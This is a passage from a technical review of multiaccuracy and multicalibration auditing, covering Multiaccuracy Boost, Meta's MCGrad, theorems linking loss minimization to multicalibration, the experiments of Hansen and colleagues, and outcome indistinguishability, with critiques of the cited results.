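| Dark-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Dark-skinned men | 25.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Light-skinned women | 23.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Light-skinned men | 30.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LFW+a, everyone | 100% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
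| Black women | 2.1% | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Black men | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Other women | 18.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Other men | 76.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Some entries for LFW+a differ from the published ones, which contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues swap the shares of Black men and non-Black women. They also report an overall error of 4.1% after auditing, but their figures for each group average to 4.9%.

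The errors on LFW+a were concentrated too, with women making up 21% of the faces and about 90% of the mistakes. Most of these errors must have come from the change of dataset, because a 23% error rate for women would alone produce an overall error of almost 5%, and the overall error on CelebA's own test images was 1.6%. So the auditor was largely correcting for that change. Doing this with little data is useful, but it is probably easier than finding a model's errors on the kind of data it learned from.

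The correction that reduced errors on women raised the error rate for men on LFW+a from 0.7% to 3.2%. In a test set of 6,880 faces, that means about 170 fewer mistakes on women and 135 more on men. Errors on men probably rose because the correction made the network more likely to answer "woman" in general, and a linear function of the autoencoder's features could not separate all the misclassified women from the men who resembled them.

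The do-no-harm theorem allows this rise from 0.7% to 3.2%. It limits a group's new error rate to three times the old one plus 4β, where β is at least the tolerance divided by the group's share of the population. Three times 0.7% is 2.1%, so the theorem permits a final rate of 3.2% whenever β is at least 0.28%. Men make up 79% of the faces, so any tolerance above about 0.002 is enough. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limit would have been 7.2%. The theorem also applies only if the auditor tests membership in the group, and nothing guarantees that a ridge regression on these features can represent the group "men". Kim and colleagues conclude that the method does not harm groups the model already classifies well, but these results don't support that.

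The last column of the table shows the results when Kim and colleagues retrained the network's last two layers on the audit set, which requires access to the network's internals. Retraining gave a lower overall error than auditing on both collections. On PPB, it left about half as many mistakes on dark-skinned women. Auditing did better for Black women on LFW+a, but the test set contains only about 145 of them, so the difference is five mistakes. When Kim and colleagues shrank the audit set, auditing improved relative to retraining. Auditing therefore makes most sense when labels are very scarce or the model is a black box.

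### Which features the auditor works on

An auditor can only find patterns in the features it receives. Kim and colleagues compared the autoencoder's features with activations from the predictor's last and second-to-last layers. On PPB, the predictor's activations worked worse than the autoencoder's features, even though the predictor had learned them for this task. The error rate for dark-skinned women after correction was 12.5% with the autoencoder, 13.6% with the last layer and 17.0% with the second-to-last.

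Kim and colleagues suggest that training a network to recognise gender on unbalanced data does little to make it keep information about skin colour, whereas an autoencoder has to keep whatever it needs to reconstruct the face. If so, an auditor that uses the predictor's own features may miss the same things the predictor misses. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The gap between 12.5% and 17.0% is about four people. On LFW+a, with the misprint corrected, the autoencoder and the last layer both have an overall error of 4.9%, compared with 4.5% for the second-to-last layer. Of the three, the autoencoder gave the lowest error for women and the highest for men.

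The auditor's output can also help people understand the predictor's errors. The function h assigns each input a number, and a large positive or negative value predicts a large error. Kim and colleagues sorted the PPB test images by the size of this number. In the first round, the three images with the largest values all showed women, both black and white, while those with values near zero showed men in suits. Perhaps the network had learned to use suits as a sign of a man. In the second round, after one correction, the images with the largest values all showed dark-skinned women.

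A developer who had no labels for race could learn from this which photographs to collect next. But it is only a demonstration based on a handful of images, and Kim and colleagues already knew from *Gender Shades* which group to expect. They did not test whether people who look at such images correctly diagnose an unfamiliar model.

### Income and disease

In two further experiments, Kim and colleagues drew the audit set from the same population as the training data, so a change of dataset could not help the auditor. The predictor in both was a neural network with two hidden layers. In each round, the auditor fitted a decision tree of depth at most five to the residuals.

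One task was to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The network trained on 27,145 people and the auditor on 3,017 others. Neither used race or gender as an input. After 50 rounds, the error on 15,060 test cases had fallen from 19.3% to 14.7%, with reductions in all four groups defined by race and gender.

A simple auditor did find large errors, but mostly in the majority, which is a little at odds with the idea that auditing finds errors in neglected minorities. White men made up 63% of the sample, started with the highest error rate and improved most, from 24.9% to 18.3%. Black women's error rate fell only from 4.8% to 4.5%. (The published table again swaps two shares; white people, not Black people, make up 90.3% of the sample.)

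The auditor had the same features as the network and a ninth as much data, yet its shallow trees removed almost five percentage points of error, so the network must have failed to learn patterns in its own training data. Kim and colleagues concede that suboptimal training may explain some of their results, though they doubt that it explains all of them. They also trained a separate network for each of the four groups on the audit data alone and got an error of 19.7%, but this doesn't settle the question because the audit set contains only about 145 Black women, which is very few for training a network.

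The other experiment used an invented disease and 60 characteristics of 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Kim and colleagues divided the people by age and sex and made the disease follow a different formula in each group, from a linear one for older women to a polynomial of degree six for younger men. They trained the network on 32,000 people, gave the auditor data on 4,000, and withheld age and sex from both.

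| Group | Share | Degree of the formula | Original error | After auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 15.0% | 1 | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| Older men | 19.7% | 4 | 10.9% | 9.0% |
| Younger women | 24.6% | 2 | 24.9% | 22.7% |
| Younger men | 40.7% | 6 | 12.8% | 11.6% |

The network did worst on older women, the group with the simplest formula. Kim and colleagues point out that this was also the smallest group, but older men were not much more numerous and had the lowest error. Since the network had no direct information about age or sex, it may have classified women using formulas that suited men. In any case, this is the situation the optimistic view describes, in which a small group has a large error that a simple rule would fix. The auditor removed more than a quarter of the error in that group, but more than a quarter of its members were still misclassified.

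### MCGrad: the score as a feature

Kim and colleagues worked with academic datasets and a few models of their own. The main evidence from commercial use concerns MCGrad, a system that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which aims at multicalibration and uses gradient-boosted decision trees as its auditor.

The central idea is to give the trees the model's score as an additional feature. In the earlier table, one group had its scores of 0.9 and 0.5 swapped. A tree that can split only on group membership finds an average error of zero for that group. A tree that also has the score can split on the group and then on whether the score is above 0.7, which gives two sets of people with mean residuals of +0.4 and −0.4. Because each tree learns its own cut-off, it can also detect a swap between 0.6 and 0.9, which Multiaccuracy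 Boost would miss.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation.
2. Train a set of trees on the remaining data to correct the current score, using the input's features and the score itself. By default there are 94 trees with at most five leaves each.
3. Add the output of the trees to the score on the scale of log-odds, and multiply the sum by the constant that fits the training data best.
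4. Measure the cross-entropy, or log loss, on the validation data. If it fell, go back to step 2 with the new score as the feature. If it did not, discard the last round and stop.
5. Run the chosen number of rounds again from the start, this time on all the data.

The constant in step 3 is usually slightly above 1 because boosted trees take small steps to avoid overfitting, which leaves the corrected scores not quite extreme enough. Multiplying by the constant fixes this, whereas trees would need many splits to approximate the same correction.

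One round is often not enough, because correcting the scores changes who shares a score. After the first round, the errors no longer correlate with tests built on the old scores, but they may correlate with tests built on the new ones, so the next round checks for those correlations. If the scores eventually stop changing, the predictor is multicalibrated on the training data for every test the trees can express. On the four public datasets where MCGrad ran longest, it used between 20 and 35 rounds.

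The extra feature also creates a new way to overfit. Among people with very low scores, a small sample may by chance contain no positive labels, and the trees could then push their scores towards zero. MCGrad prevents this by requiring the sum of f(x) · (1 − f(x)) over the people in each leaf to reach a minimum of 20. A hundred people with scores of 0.5 contribute 25, which is enough to form a leaf, but a thousand people with scores of 0.01 contribute only 9.9.

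If the first round raises the loss on the validation data, MCGrad returns the original model. Tax and colleagues found this essential for adoption, because engineers won't accept a method that might make their model worse. MCGrad stops when another round no longer helps on held-out data, whereas Multiaccuracy Boost stops when the auditor finds no correlation above the tolerance. Errors may well remain when MCGrad stops if there is too little data to learn them, and step 5 leaves no fresh data for checking the final model.

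Tax and colleagues first tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using a logistic regression as the model to correct. They measured the miscalibration of the worst group in units of its standard error. When they searched over a large collection of groups built from all the features, MCGrad reduced this figure by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the best other method. These conditions favour MCGrad because a logistic regression leaves many errors that trees can correct.

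Much of MCGrad's advantage also came from having more information. The two rival multicalibration methods received a short list of groups in advance, while MCGrad received all the features. On the task of predicting income across the United States, MCGrad lowered the worst group's miscalibration from 34.1 to 7.9. When Tax and colleagues restricted it to the features that define the listed groups, miscalibration fell only to 29.6, close to the 31.0 of its nearest multicalibration rival, so the extra features mattered far more on this task than the choice of algorithm. The result is still encouraging for the optimistic view, because nobody had to name the groups for MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues report many engineers at Meta struggle to do.

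### Results at Meta

On one of Meta's platforms, 27 models in live use relied on a standard correction called Platt scaling, which applies the same fitted curve to every score, regardless of who the person is. Tax and colleagues ran A/B tests comparing these models with versions that used MCGrad instead, with both serving live traffic side by side. MCGrad outperformed Platt scaling by a statistically significant margin in 24 of the 27 tests, and the platform switched those 24 models to MCGrad.

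For the four models with exact figures, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks rare positive cases above the rest, rose by between 1.4% and 33.4%. For the model with the largest rise, the squared loss fell by less than 0.5%. When positives are rare, a correction can greatly improve the ranking at the top while barely changing the average loss.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues evaluated about 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss improved for 88.7% of them, and for 80.3% of the 65 models in a later round. The median reduction in log loss was only 1.4% in the first round and 0.9% in the second, but the tenth of models that improved most had reductions of at least 26% and 16% respectively. These models had no earlier calibration step, so a much simpler correction might have achieved part of the gain.

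Some models got worse. In the later round, log loss rose by at least 1.75% and the calibration error by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth of models. Tax and colleagues inspected a sample of the bad cases and traced most of them to mistakes by the engineers, such as using training and test data that clearly came from different populations. This suggests that the algorithm was not the main problem, but it also exposes a weakness in early stopping, which protects a model only if the validation data resemble the data it is later used on. Tax and colleagues list drift over time among the limitations.

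Nearly all of these researchers work for Meta and report on Meta's own system. The code and the public benchmarks are open, but outsiders cannot check the production results. Those results are somewhat more credible because the platform determines A/B test outcomes automatically, using a metric and a significance test.

A bigger limitation is that the production figures cover loss, ranking and overall calibration, but not the error in the worst group. They show that correctable patterns existed, but not how many remain. The 27 models on the first platform were also boosted trees, like the auditor, so the auditor was not obviously weaker than the predictor. The results are good evidence that professionally run models still contain errors that a modest learner can find, but much weaker evidence that a small learner could do the same for a far stronger model. Tax and colleagues did not try MCGrad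 on text or images, though researchers have since applied it to language models used as judges.

### What the repeated rounds guarantee

The case for repeated rounds depended on the assumption that the scores eventually stop changing. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that the smallest change between successive rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T rounds. The multicalibration error on the training data shrinks with it, down to a floor that depends on how well the trees fit in each round. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound on the error above that floor.

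More rounds can increase the error on new data. Haimovich and colleagues ran the method on five regression datasets. The error on held-out data was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 examples, and around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. It then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets, before levelling off. Their theory suggests that the useful number of rounds grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data would justify twice as many rounds. The formal result doesn't cover ordinary trees, because it requires tests that change gradually with the score, and a tree's output jumps at each cut-off.

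*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) works out which guarantee each kind of update gives. It analyses an idealised version that minimises squared loss and stops when no available update would lower the loss by more than g. By the same arithmetic as for the simple correction, correcting for a test whose correlation with the errors has size r lowers the squared loss by at least r². So when the procedure stops, no test whose correction was available can have a correlation larger than √g in size.

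If updates can add a multiple of any test in the auditor class to the score, the corrected predictor is multiaccurate. If they can also limit the change to a band of scores, as trees do when they split on the score, the predictor is multicalibrated once its final scores are rounded to K equal bands. If updates can also depend on the test's value, the predictor satisfies a stronger property, level-set multicalibration, which means its predictions are right on average for every combination of score band and test value.

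The maximum number of updates depends heavily on what each update can change. If an update can change only one band, the multicalibration error is at most K√g + 1/K. If it can raise the scores in some bands while lowering them in others, the error is at most √g + 1/K. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 20 bands, g has to be 0.00000625 in the first case and 0.0025 in the second. The loss can fall by g at most 1/g times, so the procedure makes at most 160,000 updates in the first case and 400 in the second.

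Globus-Harris and Livni Navon describe the earlier result of Haimovich and colleagues as a guarantee only on average over the tests. That seems too harsh, because the result bounds the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is at least as large as the error on any single test. Haimovich and colleagues do leave open how rich the tests must be to give multicalibration in the usual sense.

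The rounding at the end is necessary. Suppose each input x lies between 0 and 1, and the true rate alternates between x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 over successive tiny intervals. Simple updates cannot capture this pattern, so the procedure ends with scores very close to x. Nearly every exact score then belongs to a single input whose true rate is about 0.1 away, so the predictor is badly calibrated when each exact score is considered separately. Rounding groups nearby scores together, and the deviations within each group cancel.

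Rounding only once still leaves a statistical problem, because the procedure then needs richer updates, which take more data to learn. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon give a bound for decision trees. With ten features, trees of depth two, 20 bands and five rounds, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take more than 100 billion labels, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on public datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million examples. The bound is surely very loose, but the gap also fits the optimistic view that the errors of real models are far easier to find than the worst case.

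## The view that a well-trained predictor already passes

Every error that an auditor finds can be used to lower the predictor's loss. The predictor's developers were trying to lower that same loss, usually with far more data and computing power than the auditor has. One might therefore expect them to have already removed any error that a small auditor could find.

The argument is especially strong for neural networks, because a network can contain the auditor's correction. Adding a few neurons that compute the auditor's function and subtracting a multiple of their output from the prediction gives a slightly larger network with a lower loss. If the original network was already about as good as any network of that larger size, no such correction exists and the auditor finds nothing. This would explain why Long and colleagues found so little to correct in neural networks.

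### How low loss implies multicalibration

A predictor that outputs the true rates passes every audit, and one very close to them nearly passes. But this rarely helps in practice, because real models rarely come that close. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem that doesn't require a network to be close to the true rates. They compare each network only with the best network with the same number of neurons.

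For any auditor size k and any α > 0, the following holds at all but at most (k + 2)/α network sizes. Every network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated against all auditors of size k, with tolerance √(α + ε). These auditors can use the prediction as well as the input, so they can look for errors among, say, women with scores above 0.7. A similar result holds for cross-entropy.

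The theorem is a little surprising. A multicalibrated predictor supports good decisions under many loss functions at once, so people could reasonably doubt that minimising a single loss would produce one.

With k = 100 and α = 0.01, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size is multicalibrated with a tolerance of 0.1 at all but at most 102/0.01 = 10,200 sizes. If a developer picked a size at random between one and a million, the chance of picking one of these exceptions would be at most about 1%.

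The proof starts with a network f of size n that fails the audit. Some auditor of size k then has a correlation larger than √(α + ε) with the errors of f. By the same calculation as for the simple correction, subtracting the right multiple of the auditor's function from f lowers the squared loss by more than α + ε. The corrected predictor is a network of size n + k + 2, with n neurons to compute f(x), k to compute the auditor's function and two to clip the result to between 0 and 1.

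It remains to show that extra neurons rarely help this much. Let L(n) be the lowest loss that any network of size n can achieve. L(n) lies between 0 and 1, and it never rises as n grows because a larger network can copy a smaller one. A size is exceptional if adding k + 2 neurons lowers the best loss by more than α. For k = 100 and α = 0.01, consider the sizes 0, 102, 204 and so on. The drops in L along this sequence add up to at most 1, so no more than 100 of them can exceed 0.01. There are 102 such sequences, one for each starting size from 0 to 101, and together they cover all sizes, so there are at most 102 × 100 = 10,200 exceptional sizes. At any other size n, L(n) is at most α above L(n + k + 2), so a network f that fails the audit must have a loss more than ε above L(n).

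The count is pessimistic because it allows the best loss to fall from 1 to 0. Suppose that beyond 10,000 neurons, no increase in size could lower the best loss by more than 0.02. Each sequence can then have at most one more drop of more than 0.01, so at most 102 sizes beyond 10,000 are exceptional.

A bigger weakness is that a tolerance of 0.1 gives groups little protection. It permits a mean error of 0.5 for a group that makes up a fifth of the population. The proof yields a tighter bound. Shifting the predictions of a group with share γ and mean residual r by r lowers the squared loss by γr², so |r| can be at most √(0.01/γ). That is 0.22 for a fifth of the population, but still 0.45 for a twentieth. A tolerance of 0.01 requires α + ε to be 0.0001. The network's loss would then have to be less than 0.0001 above the minimum, and the theorem would allow more than a million exceptional sizes.

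### Avoiding the exceptional sizes

The exceptions disappear if training minimises the loss plus a penalty of α/(k + 2) per neuron, over networks of every size. Błasiok and colleagues proved that a network whose penalised loss is within ε of the minimum is multicalibrated with the same tolerance as before, √(α + ε). Building in an auditor's correction would take k + 2 neurons and add exactly α to the penalty. If the correction lowered the loss by more than α + ε, the penalised loss would fall by more than ε, which is impossible for a network already within ε of the minimum. In the example, the penalty is about 0.0001 per neuron, and the best network has at most 10,200 neurons, because the penalty for any more would exceed the entire loss.

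Without such a penalty, exceptional sizes can occur, at least for simpler models. Błasiok and colleagues proved this for juntas, functions that read only a limited number of yes-or-no inputs. The size of a junta is the number of inputs it reads. Suppose the label is the majority vote of 101 random bits, and the predictor reads 90 of them. However well the predictor uses its 90 bits, an auditor that takes the majority of the other 11 gets a correlation above 0.1 with the predictor's errors. So every predictor of size 90 or less fails at a tolerance of 0.1. In general, at least k/(6π²α) sizes can be exceptional, which is within a constant factor of about 60 of the upper bound for juntas, k/α. The question is open for neural networks, but a better bound would need a different kind of proof.

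The auditor in this example finds errors in an optimal predictor because it uses inputs that the predictor lacked the capacity to include. An auditor with information that the predictor never received would have the same advantage.

### From the best network to trained networks

The theorem concerns the best networks of each size, which gradient descent may not find. Błasiok and colleagues call their setting highly unrealistic because it assumes unlimited data and computation, and they warn against concluding that fairness requires no deliberate effort. They suggest that practice might still resemble the theory for most large language models, which see each training example only once. Every step then uses fresh data and lowers the loss on the whole population, without the overfitting that comes from repeated passes. If such training ends near a minimum, the theorem should roughly apply.

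In one simple case, ordinary training is enough. The last layer of a classifier computes the log-odds as a weighted sum of features φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on. The derivative of the average cross-entropy with respect to the j-th weight is

E[φⱼ(x) · (f(x) − y)],

which is the correlation between that feature and the residual. At a minimum all these derivatives are zero. A linear auditor that works on the last layer's features therefore finds nothing on the training data, no matter how poor the features are. (A penalty on large weights or stopping early makes this only approximately true.) If such an auditor does find errors on new data, either the network has overfitted or the data have changed. Kim and colleagues could correct their face classifier using last-layer features because they audited it on a different collection of photographs.

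The guarantee covers only the distribution on which the network minimised its loss, so it doesn't apply once that distribution shifts. It also covers only groups that the auditor can recognise from the inputs. It fails for classes of models that don't include the corrected model. For example, a logistic regression plus a decision tree is no longer a logistic regression, and the logistic regression with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated.

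### The experiments of Hansen and colleagues

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested how well ordinary training does in practice. They used five tabular datasets of 11,000 to 200,000 examples each, covering income, bank marketing, credit card default, mortgages and medical visits. They also used two image datasets (celebrity faces and lymph node tissue) and two text datasets (online comments and Amazon reviews). For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or comments that mention Muslims, and measured the calibration error in the worst group.

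On the tabular data, Hansen and colleagues trained small neural networks, random forests, logistic regressions, decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 of these models. They explain that the comparison was stricter than usual because the models without post-processing also got the data that the others had to set aside for correction.

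The table shows the worst-group calibration error on the medical data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed the original multicalibration algorithm, and the newer one comes from a family based on two-player games. Isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method, fits a single rising curve from old scores to new ones and ignores groups.

| Model | No correction | Original multicalibration | Newer multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
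|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Correction helped three of the six models but did not significantly help the other three, which were well calibrated to begin with. Results were similar on most of the other tabular datasets and changed little with a second choice of groups. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms, though it made the decision tree and the support vector machine slightly worse on this dataset.

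The figure of 0.104 is the same for all six models, as is the accuracy after correction, 83.5%. Presumably the best setting gave all the training data to the correction algorithm and none to the original model. Tax and colleagues, who used the same data, report that 16.9% of the labels are 1, so always answering "no" would be right 83.1% of the time. The corrected support vector machine is therefore probably a new and rather uninformative predictor, not a repaired version of the original.

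On the mortgage data, by contrast, multicalibration reduced the worst-group error of neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions by 0.03 to 0.07. For the neural network, the lowest worst-group error required holding out 40% of the training data, which reduced accuracy by about 2% compared with holding out 10%, the best setting for accuracy. Reusing the training data for the correction avoids this loss, but it often made the worst-group error much higher, because a network that fits its training set closely has few errors left there for an auditor to find.

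Hansen and colleagues tested larger networks, including vision transformers and DistilBERT (a small language model), on images and text. The original multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer on tissue images, and from 0.060 to 0.043 for DistilBERT on online comments. Isotonic regression also lowered it in four of the six. It brought DistilBERT's error down to 0.032, lower than either multicalibration algorithm did, so most of the correctable error there was general miscalibration that had little to do with groups.

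The large networks had more correctable errors than the small ones. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the large networks had not captured the relevant groups well enough. Overfitting is another possible explanation. It makes a network too confident on new data in general, and isotonic regression can fix that kind of fault.

These experiments support the view for tabular data, but only for the groups that Hansen and colleagues chose. The theorem covers every group that a small network can pick out. A model can be well calibrated on 20 named groups and still have errors on others. Given the experimental results, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon ask whether explicit multicalibration is worth the training data it uses.

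### Later tests

In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about ordinary training. They compared uncorrected models with models corrected by a linear multiaccuracy method and by their own method, which adds shallow trees that use the score and group membership. The figures are again worst-group calibration errors.

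| Task | Original model | Uncorrected | Multiaccuracy | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of skin lesion | image network | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Toxic comments | DistilBERT | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Age from a photograph | image network | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Income above $50,000 | linear | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Amount of income | linear | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| Travel time to work | linear | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

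Jin and colleagues conclude that plain training often fails to give multicalibration. They treat travel time as an exception because the uncorrected model already did well there on a measure that weights groups by size. But the evidence against the view is weaker than it looks in the table. Three of the original models were linear, and the theorem doesn't apply to linear models. For skin lesions, the groups were based on the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, and an image network doesn't receive those records. That network also had a squared loss of 0.226, close to the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 for everyone, so it was far from well trained for the test data. The correction lowered its loss to 0.148.

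The toxic comments are the fairest test, because the groups depend on identities mentioned in the text that DistilBERT reads. On these comments, the correction removed almost four-fifths of the error. Hansen and colleagues had found an uncorrected error half as large with the same type of model and the same collection of comments, though with different groups. How close a model comes to passing evidently depends a good deal on the details of its training and testing.

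The idea behind the theorem also led to a successful prediction about language models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by making its most common answer slightly less likely at that confidence level. Training should already have made this easy improvement, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to answer.

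Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. They were not reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step, because a model often can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Models further trained to follow instructions weren't reliably calibrated either. Further training with reinforcement learning optimizes a reward instead of the prediction loss, so it doesn't push the model to remove calibration errors.

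This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it tests calibration only over a whole dataset, not for groups within it. Nakkiran and colleagues must also assume that training left no easy improvements on each set of questions separately. A low average loss does not guarantee this, because errors on a small topic barely affect the average. If a topic makes up 1% of the training data, a mean error of 0.1 on that topic adds only 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 to the overall squared loss.

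### Why Meta's models improved

MCGrad improved most of the models at Meta, which is puzzling if good training removes the errors that small auditors can find. Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues on two points. They found that isotonic regression was not competitive with MCGrad and that better multicalibration did not reduce predictive performance.

Part of the disagreement arises because Hansen and colleagues measure the size of the error, whereas Tax and colleagues, in their public benchmarks, divide it by its standard error. If half the people in each group have label 1, a mean error of 0.01 is about two standard errors in a group of 10,000 and about 20 in a group of a million. The improvements from MCGrad ranged from 3% on the smallest dataset, the medical data, to 93% on one of the two largest. More data make small errors easier to detect and correct.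 The logistic regressions in these benchmarks also left many errors that trees could correct.

That leaves the production models to explain. On one platform they were boosted trees, and Błasiok and colleagues note that decision trees, like neural networks, can absorb corrections by growing, so the type of model is unlikely to be the obstacle. The models may have been undertrained, because engineers who maintain hundreds of models do not train each one to its lowest possible loss. Drift could also contribute, since a correction trained on newer data will find new errors if users' behaviour has changed since the original model was trained. Or the correction may have used features that the original model lacked. Tax and colleagues do not separate these causes. Retraining each original model on the same data and features as MCGrad would help to do so.

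The median improvement was small, about 1% of log loss, so most of these models may have been fairly close to their best. But even if a simple correction could lower the squared loss by only 0.0025, some test may still have a correlation of 0.05 with the errors.

### What an overseer can conclude from a pass

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw too complex for a small auditor to detect. If a well-trained model passes 95% of the time whether or not it has such a flaw, the chance is still 10% after a pass. A pass mostly confirms that training worked. A failure is more informative, because it reveals an error that the developers could have removed and shows roughly where it is.

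The same problem affects monitors that try to predict when the model will do badly. A predictor that outputs 0.9 implies an estimate of its own squared loss, 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If only 70% of some group with that score have label 1, the actual loss there is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and a monitor that recognises the group can predict this. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) proves that a monitor can beat the predictor's own estimate only if the predictor fails to be multicalibrated. If good training has already made the predictor multicalibrated, a small monitor of this kind can't improve on that estimate.

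An overseer might prefer to check multicalibration directly rather than trust the training, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a new multicalibrated predictor.

Small audits are therefore most useful where the reasons to expect a model to pass no longer hold. An overseer could audit a model on data from after its deployment, give the auditor information the model did not have, or focus on models whose final training rewarded something other than accurate prediction. Many of today's language models are in that last group.

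## The view that passing the audit proves little

Another reason to doubt that a pass shows much applies however the predictor was trained. A predictor is multiaccurate if no test in the auditor class can distinguish the real labels from invented ones, which are coin flips weighted by the predictor's probabilities. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* compares this to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine wins if a judge can't distinguish it from a human. How impressive a win is depends on the judge. If the auditor is much weaker than the predictor, the invented labels can pass even if they have nothing to do with the real ones.

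### What the tests have access to

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general definition. A test A receives an input together with a label and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a set of tests, with tolerance ε, if

| Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1] | ≤ ε for every test A in the set,

where y is the real label and ỹ the invented one. An output of 1 is neither a good mark nor a bad one. The definition only asks that the test output 1 about equally often on both kinds of label. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bernoulli*, extend it to labels with many possible values, for which the predictor has to describe a whole distribution.

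As an illustration, Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or invented outcomes and tries to tell which kind it has. It could have four levels of access to the program:

| Level of access | What the board can use | Equivalent condition |
|---|---|---|
| None | each patient's file and outcome | multiaccuracy |
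| Sample | also the prediction for that patient | multicalibration |
| Query | also predictions for any other patient, real or made up | stronger than both |
| Code | also the program itself | stronger still |

A short calculation explains the first match. A test outputs A(x, 1) if the label is 1 and A(x, 0) if it is 0, so replacing the real labels with invented ones changes its average output by

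E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) · (f(x) − y)].

The first factor maps the input to a value between −1 and 1, so it is an ordinary test function, and the whole expression is its correlation with the residual. If the test also takes the prediction as input, the first factor can depend on f(x), and the condition becomes multicalibration.

Suppose half of patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell the two halves apart. A program that outputs 0.5 for everyone then passes at every level. Dwork and colleagues see this partly as good news, because 0.5 is the best prediction anyone with limited computing power could make. But they also point out that a model can be wrong without any efficient test detecting it.

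Passing at the first two levels doesn't require a powerful predictor. However complicated the truth is, some predictor about 1/ε² times the size of the tests will pass with tolerance ε, ignoring constant factors. For a tolerance of 0.05, that is 400 times. A few hundred copies of the auditor, suitably combined, could therefore pass the same audit as a huge neural network. However, *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proves that in general the predictor can't be smaller than the tests it has to satisfy.

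Query access makes the tests much stronger, because the board can use some of the program's answers to check others. Suppose the task is to count the groups of ten people in a social network who all know one another. The total can be found by counting, for each person, the groups of nine among that person's acquaintances, adding up the counts and dividing by ten. A board that can't count groups of ten itself can query the program for the counts of nine and check that they give the same total. It can then check the counts of nine against counts of eight, and continue down to groups small enough to count directly.

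Dwork and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of this problem to prove that passing can require almost as much computation as finding the true answers, even when every test takes little computation. Their proof assumes that counting such groups is as hard as it appears to be. They conclude that people who audit risk scores, such as those used in courts, should be able to query the algorithm and not just receive its past predictions. Kim and colleagues assumed query access too, but Multiaccuracy Boost only queries the predictor about inputs in its labelled data, so it doesn't use the extra power that query access gives. That power may be hard to use in practice, since few real tasks break down into smaller versions of themselves as neatly as this one does.

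### A perfect pass from random guesses

*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* gives a simple example of a useless predictor that passes the audit. Each input is a row of n random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the last sign. Labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1 here, so squared losses are four times as large as on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor class consists of the symmetric functions, which depend only on how many of the signs are +1.

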